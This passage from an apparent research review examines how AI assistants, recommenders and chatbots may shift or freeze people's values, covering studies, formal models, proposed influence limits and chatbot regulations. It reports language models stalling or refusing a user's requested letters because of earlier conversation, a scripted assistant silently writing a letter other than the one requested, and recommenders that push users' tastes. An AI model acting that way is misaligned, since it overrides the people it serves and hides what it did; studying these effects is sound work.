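### Assistants with long memories

Many AI assistants also keep a record of each user, which can go out of date when she changes her mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how six language models handle this. Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In two-thirds of the conversations, the executive defended the decision, sometimes with doubts, and then asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. In the rest, the executive came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return.

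Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested text in only 4 of 45 conversations, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied every time, so the earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance. Most of the resistance was mild. In 49 of the 73 cases, the model asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything, usually citing the executive's earlier statements.

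Such a reminder can help someone who is changing her mind by giving her something to test the new view against. It is worse if the assistant acts on her old view without telling her. In an experiment, Yang had 360 people ask a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling their investment in a start-up. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 75% of that group sent it, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. The experiment involved business decisions, but an assistant could act on somebody's old values in the same way.

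### A model of users, assistants and a changing world

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a mathematical model, developed at Google DeepMind, of a society in which everyone has an assistant with such a record. The standard version has 1,000 users, each with 60 values, and each value is a position on a scale. The model tracks each user's actual values, her assistant's record of them, and an "environment", meaning the values that would serve her best in present circumstances. For example, when AIDS appeared in the 1980s, reluctance to talk about sex began to cause deaths, so the best position on that scale moved toward openness.

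At each step, four forces change the user's values:

1. Exploration makes small random changes.
2. Social influence pulls her towards the average of her neighbours in a social network.
3. AI influence pulls her towards the assistant's record, by a fraction α of the distance between them.
4. Learning pulls her towards the environment, by a fraction w of the distance that remains.

At each step, the assistant moves its record of her values a fraction λ of the way towards her present ones. If λ is 0.1, her latest values count for 10% of the new record, those from the step before for 9%, and earlier ones for progressively less. Because the record averages in her past values, the assistant pulls her back towards her earlier ones when her values are changing. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more when it closely reflects their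 values, and that this trust increases its influence on them.

If the environment moves a distance v in the same direction at every step, the user ends up following it at a constant distance:

lag = (α + λ) × v / (λ × w)

The formula comes from balancing learning against the assistant's pull. Once everything is moving at speed v, the record stays v/λ behind the user, which is 0.02 if v is 0.002 and λ is 0.1. If α is 0.5, the assistant pulls her back by half of that, or 0.01, at each step. Learning must offset this and also move her forward by 0.002, so it must contribute 0.012 per step. If w is 0.05, that happens only when she is 0.24 behind.

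The table gives the lag for three strengths of AI pull. The last two columns use Tomašev and colleagues' formula for how much people benefit from having values that suit their circumstances, and assume that the assistant also does tasks for the user, guided by its record.

| AI pull (α) | Lag at v = 0.002 | Share of possible benefit at v = 0.002 | Share at v = 0.004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 | 99% | 97% |
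| 0.1 | 0.08 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 87% | 58% |

When circumstances change slowly, people lose fairly little benefit even under a strong pull. Doubling the speed of change doubles the lag but more than doubles the loss of benefit, which rises from 13% to 42% with the strongest pull.

The user may also fail to notice the problem. She judges the assistant by how closely its record matches her, and at a given speed the gap between them is 0.02 whether α is 0.1 or 0.5. By the model's formula, she would keep using it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the user and the assistant can agree closely while both are far behind the world. An assistant that flattered her could hide a larger gap.

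### Recovery after a sudden change

Circumstances sometimes change suddenly, as in a war or an epidemic. To simulate this, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until people's average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the AI pull was stronger. In a harsher test, they moved the environment by 1.5 at step 30 and stopped the run at step 150. People under a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those under a strong one (α = 0.5) remained far behind and kept using their assistants heavily.

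In the equations, with λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, people close half the gap after a jump in about 14 steps without AI pull, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same environment, social influence doesn't change how the average person's values move, so it can't shorten these delays, although it does reduce the random differences between people.

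Updating the assistant's record faster helps. In the simulations, recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and raising λ shortened recovery considerably. By the same calculation as before, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the 80 steps to about 27 and the steady lag from 0.24 to 0.08. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments could make the system oscillate. A record that follows every change of mood would also be useless for reminding people what they used to think.

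The paper also proposes an assistant that pulls the user toward her old values less strongly when her values are far from those her circumstances call for, and more strongly once she has caught up. In the paper's simulation, this released her from her old values, and it worked better when the record was also updated faster. But a real assistant would first have to know which values her circumstances call for, and people disagree about that. The paper acknowledges that developers would need some indirect measure.

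Tomašev and colleagues describe the people with a strong pull as trapped, but they also prove that their basic system always returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, as long as people learn at all. Strictly, then, the model shows a long delay rather than lock-in. A long delay can still do a lot of harm, especially if people's values also shape their circumstances.

In one extension of the model, institutions change partly because of outside forces and partly by moving towards the average person's values. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, they change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even with no AI pull. With an AI pull of α = 0.5, they change at a seventh of that speed. The paper calls this "double stagnation". People in such a society would look well adapted, with a lag of only about 0.03, because the institutions they had to fit would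 hardly be changing.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats any shift in people's values towards what their environment favours as an improvement. But if a dictator rewards people for informing on their neighbours, the values that serve them best are not good ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a strong pull towards people's earlier values might protect against some harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

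Each value in the model also changes by the same rule regardless of the others, so the values do not support or test one another. A user could change all sixty in a week and this would count as a quick recovery, so the model cannot represent a loss of coherence. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, people always do better with a weaker AI pull, and best with none, but this result leaves out the main reason for holding any values in place.

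Another limitation is that the AI in the basic model only pulls people towards their own past. The model therefore can't describe the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which argued for positions that researchers had chosen. An appendix adds a pull towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. If this pull is as strong as learning, the user ends up halfway between the values her circumstances call for and those the developer chose, and she stays there even if the world stops changing. Groups in very different circumstances would also become more alike without meeting, because all their assistants would pull them towards the same values.

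The basic model also leaves out assistants' effect on how well people learn. In another extension, assistants filter what users find out about the world. If half of what a user learns reflects the assistant's record rather than her circumstances, her lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. But an assistant could also explain a new disease or law better than anyone she knows. Doubling her learning speed would halve her lag, and a strong enough effect of this kind would outweigh the backward pull.

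All the numbers are illustrative, since a step in the model has no fixed length in days or years. The formula for the lag also assumes that the environment keeps moving in one direction. In the simulations, the environment drifts at random, so many of its movements cancel out, and steps of the same size would produce a much smaller lag.

It isn't clear that present AI systems pull people towards older values. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that models trained on human feedback reflected the opinions of older and religious adults less well than those of some other groups. A system that leans towards younger people's views might speed up change. But if developers kept it in use for decades without retraining it, it would eventually slow change down.

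### Feedback between one system and many users

In the basic DeepMind model, each assistant learns from one user. But developers also train one system on feedback from very many people, who then all talk to it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could fix a whole population in its existing beliefs, including false ones.

Their explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose Anna tells an AI system that strict schools are best for children, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks again, the new version agrees with her. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, and her next conversation makes the system more confident too.

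In their mathematical version, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect measurements, and would get it right in the end if they relied on those alone. They also tell one AI system what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × p × q > 1

where N is the number of people plus the one AI system, p is the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, and q is the weight that each person gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Above this threshold, new measurements keep arriving at a steady rate, but confidence grows exponentially, so the evidence soon makes almost no difference. When the product was 0.9, simulated groups approached the truth, and when it was 1.1, all of them settled on something false.

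With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold for lock-in if both weights are just over 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it pools more opinions, and the system may give each person less weight when it has more users. If the system divides a total weight of 1 among its users, the group locks in only when people trust the system more than they trust themselves. Some people may trust it that much on medicine or tax law, but probably fewer do on how to treat their children.

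Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's beliefs, and the people then revised their own. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started on both sides of the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

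Here the feedback first moved opinions a long way and then kept them from changing. AI could therefore change a society's values too quickly for anyone to test them, and then make the untested values hard to change. But this was only a simulation, in which the simulated people received no new evidence about the topics and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority. One language model also simulated every participant, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's biases.

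Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

They also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each time, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the dates. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data also record what people wrote to a chatbot about, which may be very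 different from what they value, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may be just as devout as before.

### Could lock-in be permanent?

*Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, uses "lock-in" only for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer. The WildChat data doesn't come close to showing lock-in in this sense. But the philosopher William MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely to start this century. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in how well the long-term future could go will shrink by about a third by 2100, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

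In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists mechanisms that could fix the future's course, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, and the first beings who never die, which would stop generational replacement. He is not confident that any of this will happen.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson disputes an earlier version of MacAskill's case. To lock in values forever, he argues, some power would have to keep its own values stable and impose them everywhere. That seems remotely possible only if a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and Hanson is sceptical of such scenarios. Even that power might meet rival civilisations from other stars in about a billion years. Hanson also thinks culture is already changing too fast, so he considers lock-in the less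 likely danger. But a society can suffer a great deal from values fixed for fifty years, and most of the mechanisms above could operate on that scale without any single power taking over.

### What a limit on pace would cost

A limit on how fast AI may move people's values would still let them change for other reasons, but it would do harm whenever AI was helping people keep up with the world. Suppose again that a person has twenty values, and that under such a limit she revises one a year. If circumstances make one of her values out of date every two years, the limit does her no harm. If they make three out of date each year, she falls behind by two more every year, and after five years ten of her twenty values no longer suit the world. Those ten will probably also lead her to reject some good new values.

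If she revised three a year instead, she would keep up. But if each value takes three years to settle, as assumed earlier, she would have nine unsettled at once instead of three, and the probability that a bad new value gets through would rise from 0.17 to 0.31. The better pace depends on whether an out-of-date value does more harm than a bad new one. An out-of-date value may do very little harm in a quiet decade, but it can kill people in an epidemic. The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who holds the value, as Heyrick said of gradual abolition. Developers who introduce behavioural updates in stages would also leave a harmful behaviour in place for longer.

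A limit on the pace of value change could be looser in an emergency, which would make it less harmful when circumstances change quickly. But somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency, and anyone who wanted to change people's values quickly would have a reason to declare one.

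## How could a limit on AI's influence over values be defined?

An influence limit could cap the distance between the values people hold after using an AI system and the values they would have held without it (the baseline). Researchers have proposed such limits, but these restrict how far values move, while the piecemeal condition concerns how many are changing at once. The baseline also can't be observed directly. Finally, a limit on value change would not protect people if AI left their values alone but changed their circumstances so much that those values stopped being useful guides.

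### A cap and a budget

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) contains the most explicit proposal. It argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of its rules, bounded influence, limits how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences, which the paper defines to include passing wants, practical goals and a person's sense of identity as well as values.

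The rule compares an AI system with a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. At each time t,

gap(t) = d(expected preferences at t with the AI, expected preferences at t under the baseline)

Here d is some measure of distance, and "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes. The gap must never exceed a cap, δmax, and the sum of the gaps over all times must not exceed a budget, B.

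Suppose we track one value once a week for ten weeks. The baseline stays at 0, the cap is 0.3 and the budget is 3. Three AI systems could influence the same person as follows:

| What the system does | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Largest change in one week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves her by 0.03 every week | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Moves her to 0.3 in the first week, then stops | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
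| Moves her to 0.3, then to −0.3, and back again, week after week | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |

All three stay within both limits. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits the gap at each moment, so a system may jump to the cap in a single step.

A real speed limit would restrict how much the gap can change from one week to the next. A limit of 0.03 would allow only the first system, but without a further limit, that system could still move her by 7.8 in five years. The woman in the earlier example became obedient gradually, without ever taking a large step, so a cap on the gap would have protected her where a speed limit would not. The cap would have worked only if the baseline stayed where she would have been without the influence. If a developer reset the baseline each month to her current values, slow steering would be possible again.

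A permanent cap also has a drawback, because it rules out ever revising all of our values with AI's help, whereas Neurath's sailors were free to rebuild their whole ship.

The budget counts the gap again every week, so a lasting change keeps using it up. A lasting gap of 0.1 would exhaust a budget of 3 in 30 weeks, while a shift of 0.3 that disappeared after a week would use only a tenth of it. If an AI tutor taught a student to care about evidence, that change would still count against the tutor's budget years later, long after the student had tested the new value. It would make more sense to stop counting a change after its settling time.

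One clear merit of the rule is that it also counts the influence of an AI system that holds people back, as in the DeepMind model. If a user stays at 0 while her baseline moves to 0.5, the gap is 0.5.

### Counting the values in motion

People have many values, so d has to combine many movements into one number. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of d open. Their suggestions include Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared movements, and the plain sum of the movements. For a person with twenty values, the results could be:

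| What moved | Euclidean distance | Sum of movements | Values that moved by more than 0.08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One value, by 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 1 |
| One value, by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five values, by 0.1 each | 0.224 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All twenty values, by 0.05 each | 0.224 | 1 | 0 |

Euclidean distance is the same whether one value moves by 0.224, five move by 0.1 each, or all twenty move by about 0.05 each. The plain sum differs across those cases, but it is the same for five movements of 0.1 as for one of 0.5. The number of values that change matters for the piecemeal condition, because a person can test one new value against nineteen others, but five new values against only fifteen. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a bad new value would pass 14% of the time in the first case and 21% in the second.

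A limit based on the piecemeal condition therefore needs to count how many values have moved. It could require that no more than K of a person's values have moved by more than m during the last S years, where S is the settling time. With twenty values, K might be 3, m 0.08 and S three years. The threshold m is necessary because a value that has moved very slightly can still be used to test others. But a system could then move all twenty values by 0.05 without breaking the rule, so the rule would also need to limit the total movement. It should probably also count a central value as several ordinary ones.

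The count also has to include values that are changing for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone getting divorced may already be rethinking five of her values, and under this rule her AI system should not unsettle any others. The limit would then be strictest when people most want somebody to talk to.

Kanwal and Tran's separate rule about coherence would not provide this limit. It restricts conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, for example when her wish to earn more undermines the family life she wanted the money for. A system that changed every layer at once, so that they all matched, would cause no such conflict. Anna, whose new impartiality clashed with her promise to a friend, would have more inner conflict than a complete convert, but that conflict is what allowed her to test the new value. Another of their rules tests whether the person endorses the outcome at the end of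 the period, but a complete convert would endorse it too.

### What averages hide

Suppose 1,000 people are all at 0 on some question, and an AI system moves half of them to 0.5 and the other half to −0.5. The average is still 0, so the gap is 0, even though the system has split the group in two. Similarly, in the formula for one person, her expected preferences don't change if a system is equally likely to move her either way.

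In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot argued for stricter ratings of some acts and more lenient ratings of others, so averaging all the ratings would have hidden part of its effect. Comparing the whole spread of opinions before and after would reveal a split, but not a swap in which supporters and opponents changed places. Comparing each person with her own baseline would be safest, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI, so experiments mostly measure group averages.

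It is hard to do without averages because individual measurements are noisy. Suppose a questionnaire measures each of twenty values with a typical error of 0.05. Someone who takes it twice without changing will typically seem to have moved a Euclidean distance of about 0.32, over the cap of 0.3. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this error, but it also cancels out real shifts in opposite directions.

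Measuring preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. People's answers also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A developer who questioned users every week to enforce a limit on AI's influence might therefore change their preferences by asking.

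Even perfect limits on individuals would not protect a society, because everyone can stay within them while the whole population moves together. If 1,000 people each move by 0.1, the average moves by 0.1 if they all move the same way, but typically by only about 0.003 if their directions are random. Each person uses the same amount of her budget in both cases, but only moving together weakens the outside checks on her.

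A second limit, applied across people, could deal with this by capping the share of people in whom AI had recently changed any given value. Suppose everyone is revising three of their twenty values. If the revisions are spread evenly, 85% of people have a settled view on each value, but if everyone is revising the same three, nobody has a settled view on those. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their rules are for single users, and that people who influence each other pose a joint problem that can't be solved one person at a time.

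### The baseline problem

The size of AI's influence depends on the baseline. The AI systems in the British experiments would count for about 13 points toward any limit on influence if the baseline is no persuasion, but fewer than 5 if it is a conversation with an elite debater.

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. The AI would use none of its budget if it changed a student as much as a good teacher would, and in the same direction. Changing the student less than that would also use some of the budget. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's present course includes serious harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

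The baseline also gets harder to work out the longer people live with AI, as a comment in the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out. For now, a developer can withhold a new model from some users for a month and compare them with the rest. In ten years, people who never use AI will still have friends and teachers who do. If AI has moved its users' values by 0.2 and, through those users, everyone else's by 0.15, the comparison will show an effect of only 0.05.

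Chance adds to the problem. Suppose that, without any AI, each of a society's twenty values would move up or down by 0.01 at random every month. After ten years, two such societies that started out identical would typically be a Euclidean distance of 0.69 apart, more than twice the cap of 0.3. In theory, this doesn't affect Kanwal and Tran's formula, because it compares averages over all the courses that history might have taken, but we see only one of those courses.

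Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried two baselines for measuring how much the programs that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube change their users' preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts against the program. They call this "very crude", since people's tastes change anyway. The other is how her preferences would develop if the program showed her items at random. This is a rough substitute for the baseline they wanted, which is how her preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything available. Chatbots have no equally simple substitute, because nobody would keep talking to one that answered at random.

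### A penalty instead of a cap

Carroll and colleagues used these baselines to train a recommender with a penalty for influence, which is softer than a cap. An ordinary recommender gets a score for how much the user enjoys an item with her present tastes. Theirs also got scores for how much she would have enjoyed it with her initial tastes and with the tastes she would have developed from seeing random items. The three scores had equal weight. Such a program gains little by changing someone's tastes if she would have hated what it now shows her with her initial tastes.

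They tested this only on simulated users, and they designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore easier to please. The average total scores over a session were:

| Type of recommender | Present tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
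| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users' tastes towards a single point. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced users' enjoyment, measured by their current tastes, by about 30%. The recommender that considered only the next choice also shifted people's tastes, though by less, so making a system short-sighted does not stop it from influencing them.

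In a real service, the developer would see only what people clicked on. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer the simulated users' tastes from their past choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders in the same order as the users' true tastes, so a developer might be able to spot a manipulative recommender before releasing it. But the method requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their tastes. Values are also long-term, and Carroll and colleagues admit that the method captures long-term preferences less well than momentary ones.

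Unlike a limit, a penalty also allows large enough gains to outweigh it. If changing someone's values increased her enjoyment enough, the recommender would still change them.

### A veto for every possible self

An influence limit could instead depend on whether people approve of a change, however large it is. But AI may have produced the approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Before he believes in them, Bob scores the first theory −100. Once he is a believer, he scores each further one 100. A system that adds up the scores he gives at the time will convert him if it has at least three turns. A system that follows only his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he was already a believer when it learned those preferences, it will keep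 him one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for an AI system whose actions can change what its user wants. They concluded that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. One aim is to please the user while leaving the likely course of her preferences as it would have been without the AI, which amounts to an influence budget of zero. In most of their examples, the AI could achieve this only by doing nothing.

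Another aim, their own proposal, allows influence if every version of the person would welcome it. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ is a state of mind that the person could end up in and EU_θ is how well she would expect things to go, judged from that state of mind. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another or failing the test.

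Kanwal and Tran correctly object that inaction always passes, but the last requirement rules inaction out whenever another passing policy is better from one point of view and no worse from the rest. The proposal recommends inaction so often because every possible self has a veto. In the example, Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, which are the system's only alternative to inaction, so the system does nothing.

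Suppose each of a person's possible selves independently has a 0.9 probability of accepting a policy. The probability that twenty selves would all accept it is only 0.12. A more persuasive AI system could bring people into more states of mind, each with a veto, so a more powerful system would be allowed to do less. That may be reassuring when the system is spreading conspiracy theories, but the same rule would have stopped an AI adviser from showing William Henry Brisbane the chapter that turned him against slavery, because his proslavery self would have considered the loss of his slaves worse than inaction.

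Carroll and colleagues say that if no useful action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. If they do build it, they have to judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The piecemeal condition suggests one way to judge an influence, by the values that a person would hold both before and after the change. Bob presumably wants to know the truth in either state of mind, and the conspiracy theories fail by that standard. This works only if the person keeps enough of the same values through the change.

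### When circumstances outrun values

A system could satisfy every limit above and still leave people unable to rely on their values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that even AI that tries to help people might corrupt their values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are different. AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up and their values would no longer apply.

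In a related discussion, a reader suggested that instinct is a safer guide than moral reflection, because a grand theory of society might recommend killing a whole class of people, which people would instinctively see as wrong. Dai answered that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it.

He imagined, for example, someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it all right to switch the game off? What if she saves it first, but never means to start it again? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Our feelings about killing developed among beings that couldn't be saved and restarted, so they don't tell us much here. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, since that could waste resources that have better uses.

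An influence limit would not register any change in this case, because the player's values are not moving and the gap between them and what they would have been without the discovery is zero. In the terms of the DeepMind model, the environment has jumped while she has stayed in place.

Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium. But if circumstances are strange enough, both may be unreliable.

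Dai's case rests on an imperfect analogy between AI models and people. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, while people go on learning all their lives. People have adapted values formed in villages to cities, contraception and organ transplants. But these adaptations often took decades, so they don't show that people could manage several such changes in a few years. If Dai is right, somebody has to limit how fast AI changes the world, as well as its direct influence on values.

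### Speed limits on the technology itself

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse limits of this second kind in *Technology Speed Limits*. They study how a regulator should control a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is good or bad. People can find out by using the technology on a larger scale, called learning by doing, and by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, a technology can never be scaled back, while waiting delays any benefits.

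Research on AI persuasion involves both kinds of learning. Researchers could find out only by waiting several months that most of a conversation's effect fades. A population-wide drift in one direction might become visible only once very many people used the same system. Some effects may take both scale and time to appear.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures more of the gains or because it bears less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap for each period that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. She sets the cap by working out how far she would scale up the technology herself, given what she knows. Below the cap, the firm can choose any scale and pays no tax.

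Suppose each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 2 if it is bad, and the regulator thinks it is good with a probability of 0.6. The expected gain per unit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so if she can learn more by waiting a year, she sets the cap at zero for now. A firm that bears only half the harm expects to gain 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so it would scale up at once. If the regulator's probability rises to 0.8 after a year, the expected gain to society becomes 0.4 and she raises the cap. If her probability falls, she leaves the cap at zero.

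Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about such caps. The first is that no other rule, including taxes, can guarantee society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however willing it is to take risks. In one possible case, the firm knows no more than the regulator, and then no rule can do better than letting the regulator steer the technology herself. The cap never does worse than this, even when the firm knows more. A firm that stays below the cap must have had bad news or be waiting for more information. Since the firm is less cautious than society, any reason that leads it to slow down would also justify slowing down for society's sake.

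The second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible levels. Among the rules that give the same guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace later. The others must have the same cap, but they may also pay the firm for getting closer to it. This would encourage a firm with private bad news to carry on, so the regulator would eventually want to cancel the payment. A rule she has no reason to change is useful because the firm can't gain by waiting for her to give in.

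Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow scaling gives people time to develop remedies, such as safety research or new laws, and that both results still hold when this is included.

Their cap, however, limits the scale of a technology. Before it could be used to limit value change, the regulator would have to be able to measure how far values had moved, which is much harder than counting users. Value change would also have to be irreversible. Most of the persuasion researchers have measured faded within months, which weakens the case for caution, although a value that people have really lost may be very hard to restore.

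The firm would also have to want roughly what society wants, except that it would accept more risk. A government that used AI to make its citizens obedient would not meet this condition. Nor would a company that profited from keeping people's values as they are, since it might stay below the cap when society needed to change.

Like Kanwal and Tran's, the cap also limits the level reached by each date, so a firm that has held back for years may catch up in one jump. This does no harm in the model, because the regulator keeps learning in the meantime. But a value begins to settle only after it has changed, so four years without change would not make it safe to change five values at once in the fifth.

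The most important condition is that the regulator judges results by an unchanging standard. In the model, society's gains and losses from each level of the technology are fixed from the start, and people learn only whether the technology is good or bad. If AI changed the values by which regulators and voters judge it, a harmful change could look like a success, and they would raise the cap. They would need some values that AI had not influenced, which may be difficult if the officials who set the cap consult the same AI systems as everyone else.

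## What limits on persuasion and on changes to AI behaviour exist or are proposed?

No law, and no published policy of a leading AI developer, caps how fast people's values may change or how many may change at once. The bounded influence that Kanwal and Tran propose would come closest to such a cap, but nobody enforces it. Existing rules limit things that are easier to observe, such as how long a child talks with a chatbot or whether the chatbot flatters the child. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he and the people who agreed with him wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities rather than value change.

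### Limits on exposure

Since 15 July 2026, China has regulated AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), or interim measures on human-like AI services. Whenever someone has used such a service for two hours without a break, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, but the user may then continue. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the rules require platforms to limit excessive use, but for adults they require only reminders. Work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, so the rules may not cover an assistant that someone consults about politics every day.

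Several American states also require reminders. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law also sets a three-hour interval, while Washington's requires an hourly disclosure to minors but no suggestion of a break. New York requires disclosures every three hours to adults as well as minors, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026).

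California went further in September 2026 with a law that limits how long children can use companion chatbots. By default, a child may spend one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these settings.

| Rule | Who is covered | Limit | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
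| China, since July 2026 | Everyone who uses human-like services | Reminder every 2 hours | Cyberspace regulators and other ministries |
| California, 2025 law | Known minors | Reminder every 3 hours | Injured users, in court |
| California, from July 2027 | Under-18s | 1 hour a session, 2 hours a day | Public prosecutors and harmed children, in court |

China caps fines for violations at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, although the authorities can also shut a service down, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). California's prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). The new California law also removes the old three-hour reminder, apparently from 1 January 2027,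 which would leave the state's children with neither protection for six months.

Even with a limit of two hours a day, many of a child's values could change. If she used the full two hours, she could complete the 43 hours of conversation that the earlier calculation gave for all 183 survey items in just over three weeks. A time limit makes it less likely that many of her values will change at once, but only because it reduces all her use of the chatbot, including any time she spends on algebra.

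Breaks help if they last long enough for an effect to fade. A short pause before a decision might protect someone from the brief shift towards self-interest that Rahman and colleagues measured, but changed opinions about policies took months to fade. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, points out that a persuader doesn't have to convince people permanently if they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. A daily limit on use still lets them come back the next day.

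California's default setting for memory may matter more than the time limit. Operators must switch off a companion chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for children, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Without that memory, it would be harder for a chatbot to lead a girl step by step towards obedience, as in the earlier example. It would have no record of how far her views had already shifted, though this also means it couldn't remind her of what she used to think.

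### Limits on technique

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain ways of influencing people, however briefly a system uses them. The ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and it has several conditions. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, explains that all of them must hold together:

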